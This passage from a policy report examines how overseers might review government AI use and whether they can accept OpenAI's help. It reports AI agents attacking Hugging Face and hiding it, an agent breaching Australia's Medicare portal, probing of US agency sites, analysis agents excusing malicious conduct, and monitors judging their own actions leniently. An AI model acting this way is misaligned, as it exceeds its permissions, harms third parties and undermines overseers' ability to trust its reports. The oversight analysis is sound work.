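Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An automated check could well have detected playground markings in a recent satellite image. Such a check also adds another output that officers may accept without much thought and that reviewers will need to find in the log.

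### What a complete log cannot show

OpenAI wants its pilot tools to help reviewers understand how AI "affected outcomes". This is harder than reconstructing events, because the AI changed a commander's decision only if the same commander would have decided differently without it. A log can record the actual decision perfectly, but not the one the commander would have made without the AI. In Minab, even a flawless record of Maven's recommendation would not show whether officers using maps, spreadsheets and the same old database would have chosen the same building.

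A record of human approval also doesn't show that the person exercised independent judgment. They may have approved the output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Defense One (2026) described Wharton business school research on a similar pattern, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". People who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. An analyst who studied an answer for four minutes before approving it would leave much the same log entry as one who left it open for four minutes and approved it without reading it.

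Experiments can measure the average effect of an AI recommendation on officers' decisions. Suppose an agency gives 200 officers the same old case file, and a random half of them also receive an AI recommendation to strike. If 60 officers with the recommendation approve the strike and only 40 without it do, the recommendation raised approvals by about 20 percentage points. An inspector general could use that result to argue for stricter checks, but could not tell from it which of the 60 would have approved anyway.

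For a single decision, the best available evidence is a judgment that the official recorded before seeing the AI's answer. The analyst in the *Orchid Star* case could have typed "probably fertilizer, low confidence" before running the agent, and a reviewer would know that the answer had changed the analyst's mind. Recording a judgment takes less than a minute, though people in a hurry may type anything. It works only when the official has seen enough of the evidence to form a view, so it would have been impractical for most targets on the first day of the Iran war if officers first learned of them from Maven.

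## Using AI to review how agencies use AI

OpenAI's claim that manual oversight "cannot scale" is right about the volume of records. If an agency takes a million AI-assisted actions in a year, a reviewer who reads 50 records a day would need about 83 years to finish. But part of the shortage of reviewers has nothing to do with AI. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) cites a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, that the average Cabinet inspector general's office had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. Reversing that cut would increase those offices' current staff by about 23%, which would help with ordinary audits but would hardly matter if the number of records grew a hundredfold.

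Even with so many records, overseers may not need AI. They may not have to read every record, and sometimes a much simpler program can process them.

### What a random sample can find

Financial auditors rarely check every payment a company makes. They check some of them, and a reviewer of AI-assisted actions could do the same. Suppose that 0.1% of the agency's million actions, or 1,000, break the rules. If a reviewer picks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

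1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Each record has a 99.9% chance of being lawful, and the reviewer finds nothing only if every record in the sample is lawful. With a sample of 500, the chance of finding at least one unlawful record is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer needs about 2,995 records, which would take one person 60 working days to read.

In this formula, the number of records an overseer needs to check does not depend on the total number of actions. If the agency took 100 million actions and broke the rules at the same rate, checking 2,995 records would still give a 95% chance of finding a violation. An overseer who only wants to know whether an agency breaks the rules at least once in a thousand actions can therefore find out by checking records by hand.

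Finding every violation is much harder than finding one. Someone who read random records for a year would get through 12,000 and find about 12 violations. That is enough to estimate that the true rate is between 0.05% and 0.17%, and an inspector general could write a useful report on it. But the other 988 violations would remain undiscovered, and if each was an unlawful search of someone's messages, 988 people would have no remedy.

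How much this matters depends on the violations, which often share a cause. If 800 of the 1,000 come from one badly configured agent, a reviewer who finds one can ask for the rest of that agent's records and soon find the other 799. On the NSA's alert list, for example, one faulty process had produced thousands of improper entries. By contrast, a single unlawful airstrike has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,995 records, so sampling is a poor way to oversee airstrikes. A small team could examine every targeting decision and sample only the routine searches and emails.

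Sampling also depends on a complete list of actions and on a reviewer, not the agency, choosing from it.

### Exact rules and simple software

When a rule is exact enough, an ordinary program can check every record without a language model. In January 2023 the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of US inspectors general, reported using data matching to check more than 33 million applications for pandemic loans. Its analysts compared suspicious Social Security numbers with government records and identified 69,323 questionable numbers that applicants had used to obtain $5.4 billion.

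The same approach would work for a rule that analysts may search only for approved names, or only with a supervisor's signature, but not for a rule that each search must have an adequate reason. An analyst might give the reason in a paragraph of prose, which a person or an AI system would have to read and judge. OpenAI's argument is strongest for rules like this one, when there are too many cases for people to read and each case matters too much to rely on a sample.

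### What a review tool would flag

Suppose an AI tool reads all one million records. It has a recall of 90%, which means that it flags 900 of the 1,000 violations. It also wrongly flags 2% of lawful actions. That sounds like a good tool, but there are 999,000 lawful actions, and 2% of them is 19,980. The tool's precision, the share of its flags that are true violations, is

900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

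A person therefore has to read about 23 flags to find one violation. The table compares this with other ways of reviewing the same million records, on the generous assumption that people recognize every violation they read.

| Method | Records a person reads | One person's working days | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 500 | 500 | 10 | 0 or 1, usually |
| Random sample of 2,995 | 2,995 | 60 | About 3 |
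| Tool with 2% false alarms | 20,880 | 418 | 900 |
| Tool with 0.2% false alarms | 2,898 | 58 | 900 |
| No tool, every record | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The tool helps a small staff find violations, because a record it flags is 43 times as likely to be a violation as one chosen at random. But one reviewer would need about 21 months to get through a single year's flags, and would fall further behind every year. A team of five could do it in about four months. Setting the tool to flag only the most suspicious records would shorten the queue, but it would also make the tool miss more violations.

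Nearly all the work comes from false alarms, so a buyer should ask about the false-alarm rate before asking about recall. Cutting that rate from 2% to 0.2% saves 360 days of reading, while raising recall from 90% to 99% finds 90 more violations but saves no time. False alarms could also burden the agency. If reviewers asked it to explain each flag, officials would have to answer nearly 20,000 questions about lawful work, which would give the agency a good excuse for answering slowly.

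The 100 violations the tool misses may not resemble the 900 it finds. If the tool handles messages in one language badly, it could miss every violation in that language, and reviewers who read only the messages it flags would never learn about them.

Human reviewers also miss relevant material. In 2011 the legal researchers Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared manual and software-assisted review in five searches of a large collection of Enron's emails. The software-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for the manual reviews, which also marked many more irrelevant documents as relevant. The software was much older than language models and the task was simpler than judging an official's conduct, but the result is a good reason not to assume that human review is flawless.

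### Audit offices that already use AI

The Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) uses AI in its routine work. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) described tools that transcribe and summarize interviews, as well as a chatbot being developed to help staff find directives. Employees test each use on public data before authorized staff apply it to VA data. A subcommittee handles risks to privacy, security and data quality. The office has also shared its AI guidance with other inspectors general.

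A year later, the office was using AI to review the evidence itself. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that inspectors used Microsoft's Copilot Chat on interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations.

One review that used Copilot Chat, published on November 12, concerned patients whom VA hospitals hold against their will. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026), only 48 of 133 facilities tracked such holds. About 20% of the policy documents that 119 facilities submitted were incomplete, unsigned or both. Inspectors could check findings like these by hand in a few weeks. They did not check whether the policies complied with state law, though 95% of the facilities that had a policy said theirs did. A language model could greatly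 speed up the tedious work of comparing 119 policies with state laws, but having the tool did not lead the office to make that comparison.

This is decent evidence that inspectors find AI useful, but weak evidence that it is accurate. The office's strategy calls for testing and monitoring tailored to each use but contains no error rates. Hospital policies are also much easier to review than the logs of a thousand agents.

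Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, has used software on a larger scale for years. It introduced its own chatbot in 2023, and its program ALICE scans new procurement notices every day and emails auditors about suspicious ones. Auditors can check a flagged notice by reading it in full, but checking a flag is often harder for someone investigating AI agents, because a single agent's record may be longer than a book.

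### The Hugging Face logs

The best evidence on that harder problem comes from an investigation of OpenAI itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, eight days after OpenAI announced its oversight initiative.

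Three investigators, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Albergotti (2026) estimated in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone held as much text as 10,000 novels. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people then had to judge which pages were reliable.

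Many of those pages were wrong. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

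The summaries were also too lenient. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. When the investigators had a second analysis agent check that summary, it replied that the first agent may have been too harsh, partly because the conduct had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the misbehaving agents talked to each other. A human investigator might make a factual error late in a long document, but would be very unlikely to accept that approval as an excuse.

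GPT-5.6 Sol was itself involved in the incident, running roughly 5% of the agents. A research model that the investigators could not query ran the rest. METR noticed no specific lie in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected one.

Even so, METR concluded that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both judgments are probably right. They support OpenAI's claim that people cannot read everything, but also suggest that reviewers should check an AI's account of the records before relying on it.

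The investigators manually checked the most important claims and told the analysis agents to set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, which they could not have learned from even a very long summary.

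More complete records seem to have helped them at least as much as AI did. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, which OpenAI had selected more broadly. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the overall story "shifted greatly" then. They never received some records, and Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs.

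Cost also matters for a small oversight body. METR used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. If OpenAI's whole $5 million went on credits valued in the same way, it would pay for about 12 investigations of that size, with nothing left for training. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, because processing so much data under the original limit was too slow.

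Greenblatt worried that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them. One incident and one model cannot establish a trend, and this case was unusually hard. An inspector general checking whether analysts had permission for 20,000 searches needs a much simpler answer than METR did.

### When one model reviews another

Researchers have long suspected that language models judge their own work too leniently. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarized earlier experiments in which advanced models recognized and favored their own output, and the bias grew with their ability to recognize it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models monitoring agents for safety were more lenient toward actions presented as their own. The gap was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, which a reviewer needs to catch.

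Models' bias toward their own answers may be smaller than early experiments suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) pointed out that when a strong model prefers its own answer to a weak model's, it may be right, and that earlier methods did not separate this from bias. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers had four models judge cybersecurity plans after swapping the names of the models that wrote them. Across 108 comparisons, the judges did not, on average, favor plans that carried their own name. But the swap changed only the names, so a model might still favor its own style of reasoning.

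An AI judge might also favor other models from its own supplier. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no sign of this in a small check. A DeepSeek judge gave scores about 0.12 points higher than a Google judge did, whether or not the output came from another DeepSeek model.

Shared errors are a bigger problem than favoritism, and there is better evidence for them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a supplier raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models shared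 more errors, even when their suppliers differed.

The same researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own supplier. In an agency, an AI reviewer could approve an analyst's AI-generated report because both models misread the same intercept.

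Using a different supplier's model helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. To express what that costs, the researchers used the formula

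n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is their average correlation and n_eff is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. On the same pairs, three Google models had a correlation of 0.42, so the judges from three suppliers were, if anything, less independent than three from a single supplier.

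In the example of the million records, the first tool missed 100 violations. A second tool with the same recall and unrelated errors would catch 90 of them and leave 10. If the two tools' misses had a correlation of 0.56, the second would catch only about 40 and leave 60. The studies concerned multiple-choice questions and pairs of replies, so the correlation for agency records could be higher or lower.

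Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models were much more independent of small open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. The correlation between the two groups was 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A tool that wrongly flagged a third of lawful actions would add more than 300,000 false alarms, so a weak model would be more useful as a second opinion on a few hundred disputed records than as a filter for every record.

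Switching to a different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models that grade work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning.

### How people respond to flags

The table above assumes that people judge each flag correctly, which automation bias makes doubtful. A reviewer may accept a false alarm as a real violation, or overlook a violation because the tool did not flag it.

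Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of mistake in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Student volunteers did a simulated flying task with gauges to watch, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the volunteers who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid wrongly prompted volunteers to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that the prompt was wrong.

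In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly wary of its advice. People who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their knowledge instead of assigning it, so the pattern may have other causes. But it is a warning for OpenAI's training program, because a half-day introduction might make skeptical reviewers trust AI too much.

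Researchers have not always found that people defer more to machines than to human experts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and reported in 2023 that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. People may still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

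Long queues of false alarms also make people stop expecting to find anything. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modeled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A queue of flags with a precision of 4.3% falls between the last two conditions. If reviewers missed, say, 20% of the violations in the queue, they would find only 720 of 900 that a tool had flagged.

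### What human judgment requires

Having a person sign each finding is an easy way to formally satisfy OpenAI's principle that AI should "strengthen, not replace" judgment. The principle is much harder to satisfy in practice when the official and the reviewer both rely on AI.

VA already has this arrangement. In June 2026 VA OIG published a review of how the department's clinicians used two chat tools. The inspectors themselves use one of them, Copilot Chat. VA OIG had earlier warned that such tools posed a risk to patient safety. There is no sign that this overlap led the inspectors to miss anything. But a tool that tends to drop the word "not" when it summarizes a doctor's notes may also drop it when it summarizes an inspector's interview with the doctor.

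A reviewer exercises judgment only if they could realistically disagree with the tool. That requires the original records, enough time to read them and permission to disagree. A supervisor could check for this without rereading any records, by looking at the share of flags the reviewer rejects. If only 4.3% of flags are correct, a careful reviewer should reject about 96% of them. A reviewer who upheld half would wrongly uphold more than 9,500 flags against officials' actions.

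People also have to decide what the tool may ignore. The overseer should set the threshold for flagging something, not the supplier and certainly not the agency under review.

The easiest way to measure a tool's recall is to plant test cases. Suppose an inspector general writes 100 realistic violations, mixes them into the records under review and finds that the tool flags 90. The true recall for violations like these is then probably between 82% and 95%. Airport security has used a similar method for years, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted cases can also test human reviewers, and they keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. The method's weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of violation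 they have thought of.

A blind review of unflagged records covers some of that gap. The reviewer reads a mixture of flagged and unflagged records without knowing which are which, so the tool's opinion can't influence the reading. But the method measures recall poorly. Once the tool has flagged 900 violations, only about one in 9,800 unflagged records is a violation, and a reviewer would have to read about 29,300 unflagged records for a 95% chance of finding one. If a reviewer read 3,000 and found nothing, the tool might still have missed nearly 1,000 violations, which would put its recall below 50%.

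The better reason for blind review is that people notice things nobody asked about. The novelist Robin Sloan observed in *digital pantograph* that having a language model read documents for you gets you answers to your questions, while reading them yourself also gives you new ones. A reviewer checking permissions might notice that analysts had started pasting whole databases into a chatbot.

A second supplier's model is worth having despite the shared errors, partly because a supplier's safety filters can block legitimate analysis. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyze its own logs of the July attack, the suppliers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. As the programmer Simon Willison recounted, the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. METR had trouble with similar filters until OpenAI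 switched them off. Overseers of national security agencies will often have to examine records about weapons and hacking, and they should not need a supplier's permission to do so.

A team of five, which can read about 60,000 records a year, could do most of these checks. With the tool described above, the team could read all 20,880 flagged records and a blind sample of 29,300 unflagged ones, and still have time for test cases. It could find up to 900 violations this way, compared with about 60 if it read records at random. But the plan depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and OpenAI gave no figure for it in August. If the rate were 5% instead of 2%, there would be about 50,850 flagged records, and reading them would take most of the team's year.

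## Whether overseers can take help from a supplier they may have to investigate

OpenAI is offering free help to overseers who want an AI review tool. It also sells AI to the agencies whose records the tool would examine, and several public bodies are already investigating or testing the company. Its help could make a review less independent, or make it look that way, even if nobody at OpenAI tried to influence the result.

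### What independence means for an auditor

GAO publishes and follows the *Government Auditing Standards*, which auditors call the Yellow Book. A federal statute requires inspectors general to follow them in their audits. Under the standards, an auditor is independent in fact (the current edition says "of mind") if nothing improper influences the auditor's judgment, and independent in appearance if a "reasonable and informed third party" would see no good reason to think that anything improper had influenced it.

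A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to judge unfairly, while bias is the unfair judgment itself. An inspector general whose office had received $400,000 of OpenAI credits would have a conflict in a review of OpenAI's models, but might still write a fair report, or might be too harsh to prove that the credits had no effect. Auditing standards deal with conflicts because outsiders can see a gift but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

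The Yellow Book allows auditors some connections to the organizations they audit, but they have to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are, and apply safeguards or turn down the audit. Free credits could create a self-interest threat, because the office would have a stake in keeping them. Auditors must also assess the independence of outside specialists whose work they use, which would presumably include an OpenAI engineer who helped them interpret a log.

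Federal judges must step aside from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Members of congressional committees have no such duty, and voters don't expect them to be neutral. But a committee that wants people to believe its findings also has reason to avoid gifts from the companies it investigates.

### Public bodies that are examining OpenAI

On August 10, eight days before OpenAI launched the initiative, 29 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to publish the logs of the July attack on Hugging Face. They also asked him to answer 23 questions by August 24, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test without authorization and how many incidents the company had reported to any government. OpenAI had already included the idea of helping overseers in its July 8 principles, before the attack became public.

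In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, pressed OpenAI about the attack and its agents' efforts to hide it (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called on it to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' safety. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

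Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how common such incidents were, since companies might never report many of them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, described the agency's covert test of the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT and three rival chatbots. Covert testers need the supplier to treat them as ordinary customers. If GAO had used an account donated by OpenAI, the company could have recognized the tester.

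Inspectors general may have questions for OpenAI too. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had accessed accounts or nonpublic data at the commission. Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as one of its outside assessors, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its systems. Inspectors general oversee all three agencies and could investigate. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who covers the Census Bureau, also audits the export controls that keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries. That office could plausibly qualify for OpenAI's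 credits and have reason to investigate OpenAI in the same year.

### The late notice to Australia

The most awkward case for OpenAI began in June, when one of its internal agents hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

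| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and nonpublic data |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
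| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw |

OpenAI thus recorded the breach about six days before it launched an initiative on democratic oversight, and told the government concerned 29 days after recording it. There may be an innocent explanation, since the security team found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and probably had no part in the August announcement. OpenAI also said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. But even after the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

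After OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and that an inquiry would consider whether it could face criminal charges (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee on October 6. He admitted that it would have been more appropriate to tell government officials directly (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Kwon said OpenAI had since begun reporting such incidents immediately.

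An Australian body could hardly accept OpenAI's credits while it was involved in the inquiry. Any overseer that relies on OpenAI for its tools may also have to depend on the company to report its own failures.

### Sales to the agencies under review

One argument against accepting OpenAI's help is that the company wants agencies to buy more AI, so it would presumably like their overseers to find that the AI works well. OpenAI's 2025 deal with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million, 40 times the $5 million it has promised overseers, though the department committed just under $2 million when it signed. OpenAI did not give a price when it described the agreement of February 2026, so outsiders cannot work out how much it now earns from the military.

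OpenAI has also been recruiting people who know its government customers well. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, has sat on its board since June 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that Driscoll left the Pentagon in September after months of tension with Hegseth and joined OpenAI in November as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, particularly among US allies, and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Driscoll expected the technology to reduce paperwork and help people make sense of more information.

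*OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, as saying that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its business with government agencies. The article also reported his concern that the role could raise conflicts of interest. Lee was commenting on the appointment, not the oversight initiative.

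Federal law bars a former official of Driscoll's rank from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but not from working for one of its suppliers. But if OpenAI's engineers were helping the Army's auditors review a program that Driscoll had approved as secretary, OpenAI would have to keep Driscoll away from that work, and the auditors would have to make sure it did.

OpenAI's main safeguard is its promise that participating institutions will control the evidence, outputs and findings. This closes the most obvious route for influence, since a company can't soften a report it never sees. The promise does not cover the choice of recipients. If OpenAI gave credits to a friendly overseer and turned down a hostile one, it could affect which agencies received close scrutiny without changing any findings. Published selection criteria would make that harder.

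### Reviews of OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's interest in a review depends on whose AI the agency used:

| What the overseer is reviewing | The finding that would suit OpenAI | How far to rely on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's conduct with no AI involved | None in particular | Ordinary use of its tools is fine |
| An agency's use of a rival's model | The rival's model caused the error | Check findings against the rival with another tool |
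| An agency's use of OpenAI's model | An official or bad data caused the error | Get technical answers from OpenAI, but do the analysis without it |
| OpenAI's own conduct | The company acted reasonably | Only for evidence |

A supplier's software can also create a conflict of interest when an overseer uses it to investigate the supplier's rival. If an inspector general used OpenAI's software to examine a failure that involved Claude, a finding against Claude could help OpenAI win the next contract, and Anthropic would have good reason to complain. Even if the software were accurate, the inspector general would need a second tool to show that.

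OpenAI's tools might also miss some errors when overseers use them to review OpenAI's own model, since models from one supplier tend to make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI says the tools will be model-agnostic "where feasible". This should usually be feasible on ordinary computers, because language models take in and return text, so a program can send the same request to any of several suppliers. It is harder on classified systems, where a reviewer can use only the models that security officials have approved. An overseer could deal with the uncertainty by agreeing to join a pilot only if it includes a second supplier's model.

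The best argument for accepting some help is that OpenAI knows things that overseers don't. Australian ministers said they were not confident they understood what the agent in the Medicare portal had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing. A reviewer of an AI-assisted decision could also need OpenAI to explain an error code, the difference between two versions of a model or a gap in a log. Refusing to ask would probably make the review worse, and would not make it more independent in any useful sense.

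Overseers can ask a company for facts without letting it interpret them. For decades, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has invited the aircraft's manufacturer to join the fact-finding, because its engineers know the parts best, but has kept them out of the analysis of the cause. RAND, a research organization, warned in a study for the board around 2000 that even this arrangement was vulnerable to conflicts of interest, and recommended that the board develop more technical resources of its own. An overseer of AI could adopt the same rule and heed the same warning. OpenAI's engineers could explain how a log works, in writing and on the record, while people with no tie to the company decided what the log showed.

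### Goodwill and dependence

Small gifts may affect judgment even when the recipient means to be fair. In 2016, Colette DeJong and colleagues compared the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors with records of meals that drug companies had bought them. Doctors who received even one promotional meal, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who received none. The companies may have chosen doctors who already liked their drugs, so the study does not prove that the meals caused the difference. Credits also differ from meals because they go to an institution rather than to individual auditors. The goodwill they might create toward the supplier is therefore a fairly weak reason to refuse them.

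Dependence is a more serious problem. By the end of a free year, an office's staff would have learned one supplier's products, adapted their procedures to them and perhaps stopped doing some of the work by hand. If the credits then ran out, the office would have to pay for the tool or give it up. The office could worry that a harsh report might affect the next year's credits, even if OpenAI made no threat.

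This risk is much greater for small bodies, which also need the help most. GAO received about $812 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Defense Department's inspector general has a budget of just over $500 million. PCLOB's was about $14 million when it had all its members. A tenth of OpenAI's $5 million would equal 0.06% of GAO's budget, about 0.1% of the inspector general's and 3.6% of PCLOB's. GAO could replace that from its own funds without much difficulty, but PCLOB might have to cut two or three staff.

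### When the government may accept free goods and services

Under existing US law, a federal agency may not add to its budget from outside, in money or in goods, unless a statute lets it accept gifts. Congress controls spending partly by setting each agency's budget, and an agency that collected donations could escape that control. Many departments have statutes that let them accept gifts, but the scope varies. PCLOB's founding statute does not appear to let it accept them.

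An inspector general might be able to use the parent department's gift authority, but the department's leaders would normally decide whether to accept the gift. The agency under review could then have a say in whether its reviewer got better tools.

OpenAI's technical support comes under a different law, the Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending money that Congress has not given them. The Act also prohibits officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to stop people from working for the government without a contract and then demanding payment. GAO and the Justice Department have long read the ban as allowing unpaid work if the person agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for money, unless the law sets a salary for the job. OpenAI's engineers could probably help an agency on those terms.

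The act can also affect free software. Online terms of service often require the user to cover the supplier's legal costs without limit. The Justice Department concluded in 2012 that a federal employee who accepts such a clause for the government violates the act, because Congress has not approved an unlimited debt. An overseer would have to negotiate different terms before using the credits.

Congress's own gift rules usually let House and Senate members and staff accept gifts worth less than $50 each, and less than $100 a year in total from one source, but not from a company that employs lobbyists, as OpenAI does. Both chambers make an exception for training that serves the chamber's interest, but they generally prohibit private donations for official work, including donated services. A committee's staff could therefore attend OpenAI's classes fairly easily, but the committee probably could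 not accept $100,000 of credits.

| Body | Free training | Free credits | Simplest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Yes, if it serves the chamber | Probably not | Buy access with committee funds |
| GAO | Probably | Only if a statute permits the gift | Buy access |
| Inspector general | Probably | Perhaps, through the parent department | Buy access from the office's own budget |
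| Surveillance court | Safest through the courts' own training center | Hard to justify | Appoint an outside technical expert |
| PCLOB | Probably | Apparently no authority | Buy access |
| Foreign or state body | Depends on local law | Depends on local law | Buy access |

The surveillance court has a particular reason to refuse credits. It can enforce orders that require communications companies to hand over customers' messages, and an AI company that stores millions of conversations could receive such an order. The judges would not want to use software donated by a company whose case they were deciding.

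### The one-dollar deals

Agencies can avoid most of the gift rules by paying a small price, which makes the deal a purchase rather than a gift. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price, Google charged 47 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

These prices do nothing to prevent dependence. Long-standing federal purchasing rules warn officials to guard against "buying-in", in which a seller offers a price below cost and expects to make up the loss later. But the deals have one advantage over the oversight credits, which is that every eligible agency gets the same price. An inspector general who buys at that price owes OpenAI no special favor, and OpenAI cannot easily withdraw the discount from one office over an unwelcome report.

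An overseer that can lawfully accept free credits could get similar protection from a written agreement. The agreement should fix the amount and end date at the start, prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the credits because of a finding, and let the overseer publish the tool's error rates. OpenAI offered none of these terms in August, but its announcement doesn't rule them out. The overseer should also disclose the gift in any report that relied on it, and plan how to finish a review without OpenAI's tools, since the review might unexpectedly lead to OpenAI.

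### Other ways to build capacity

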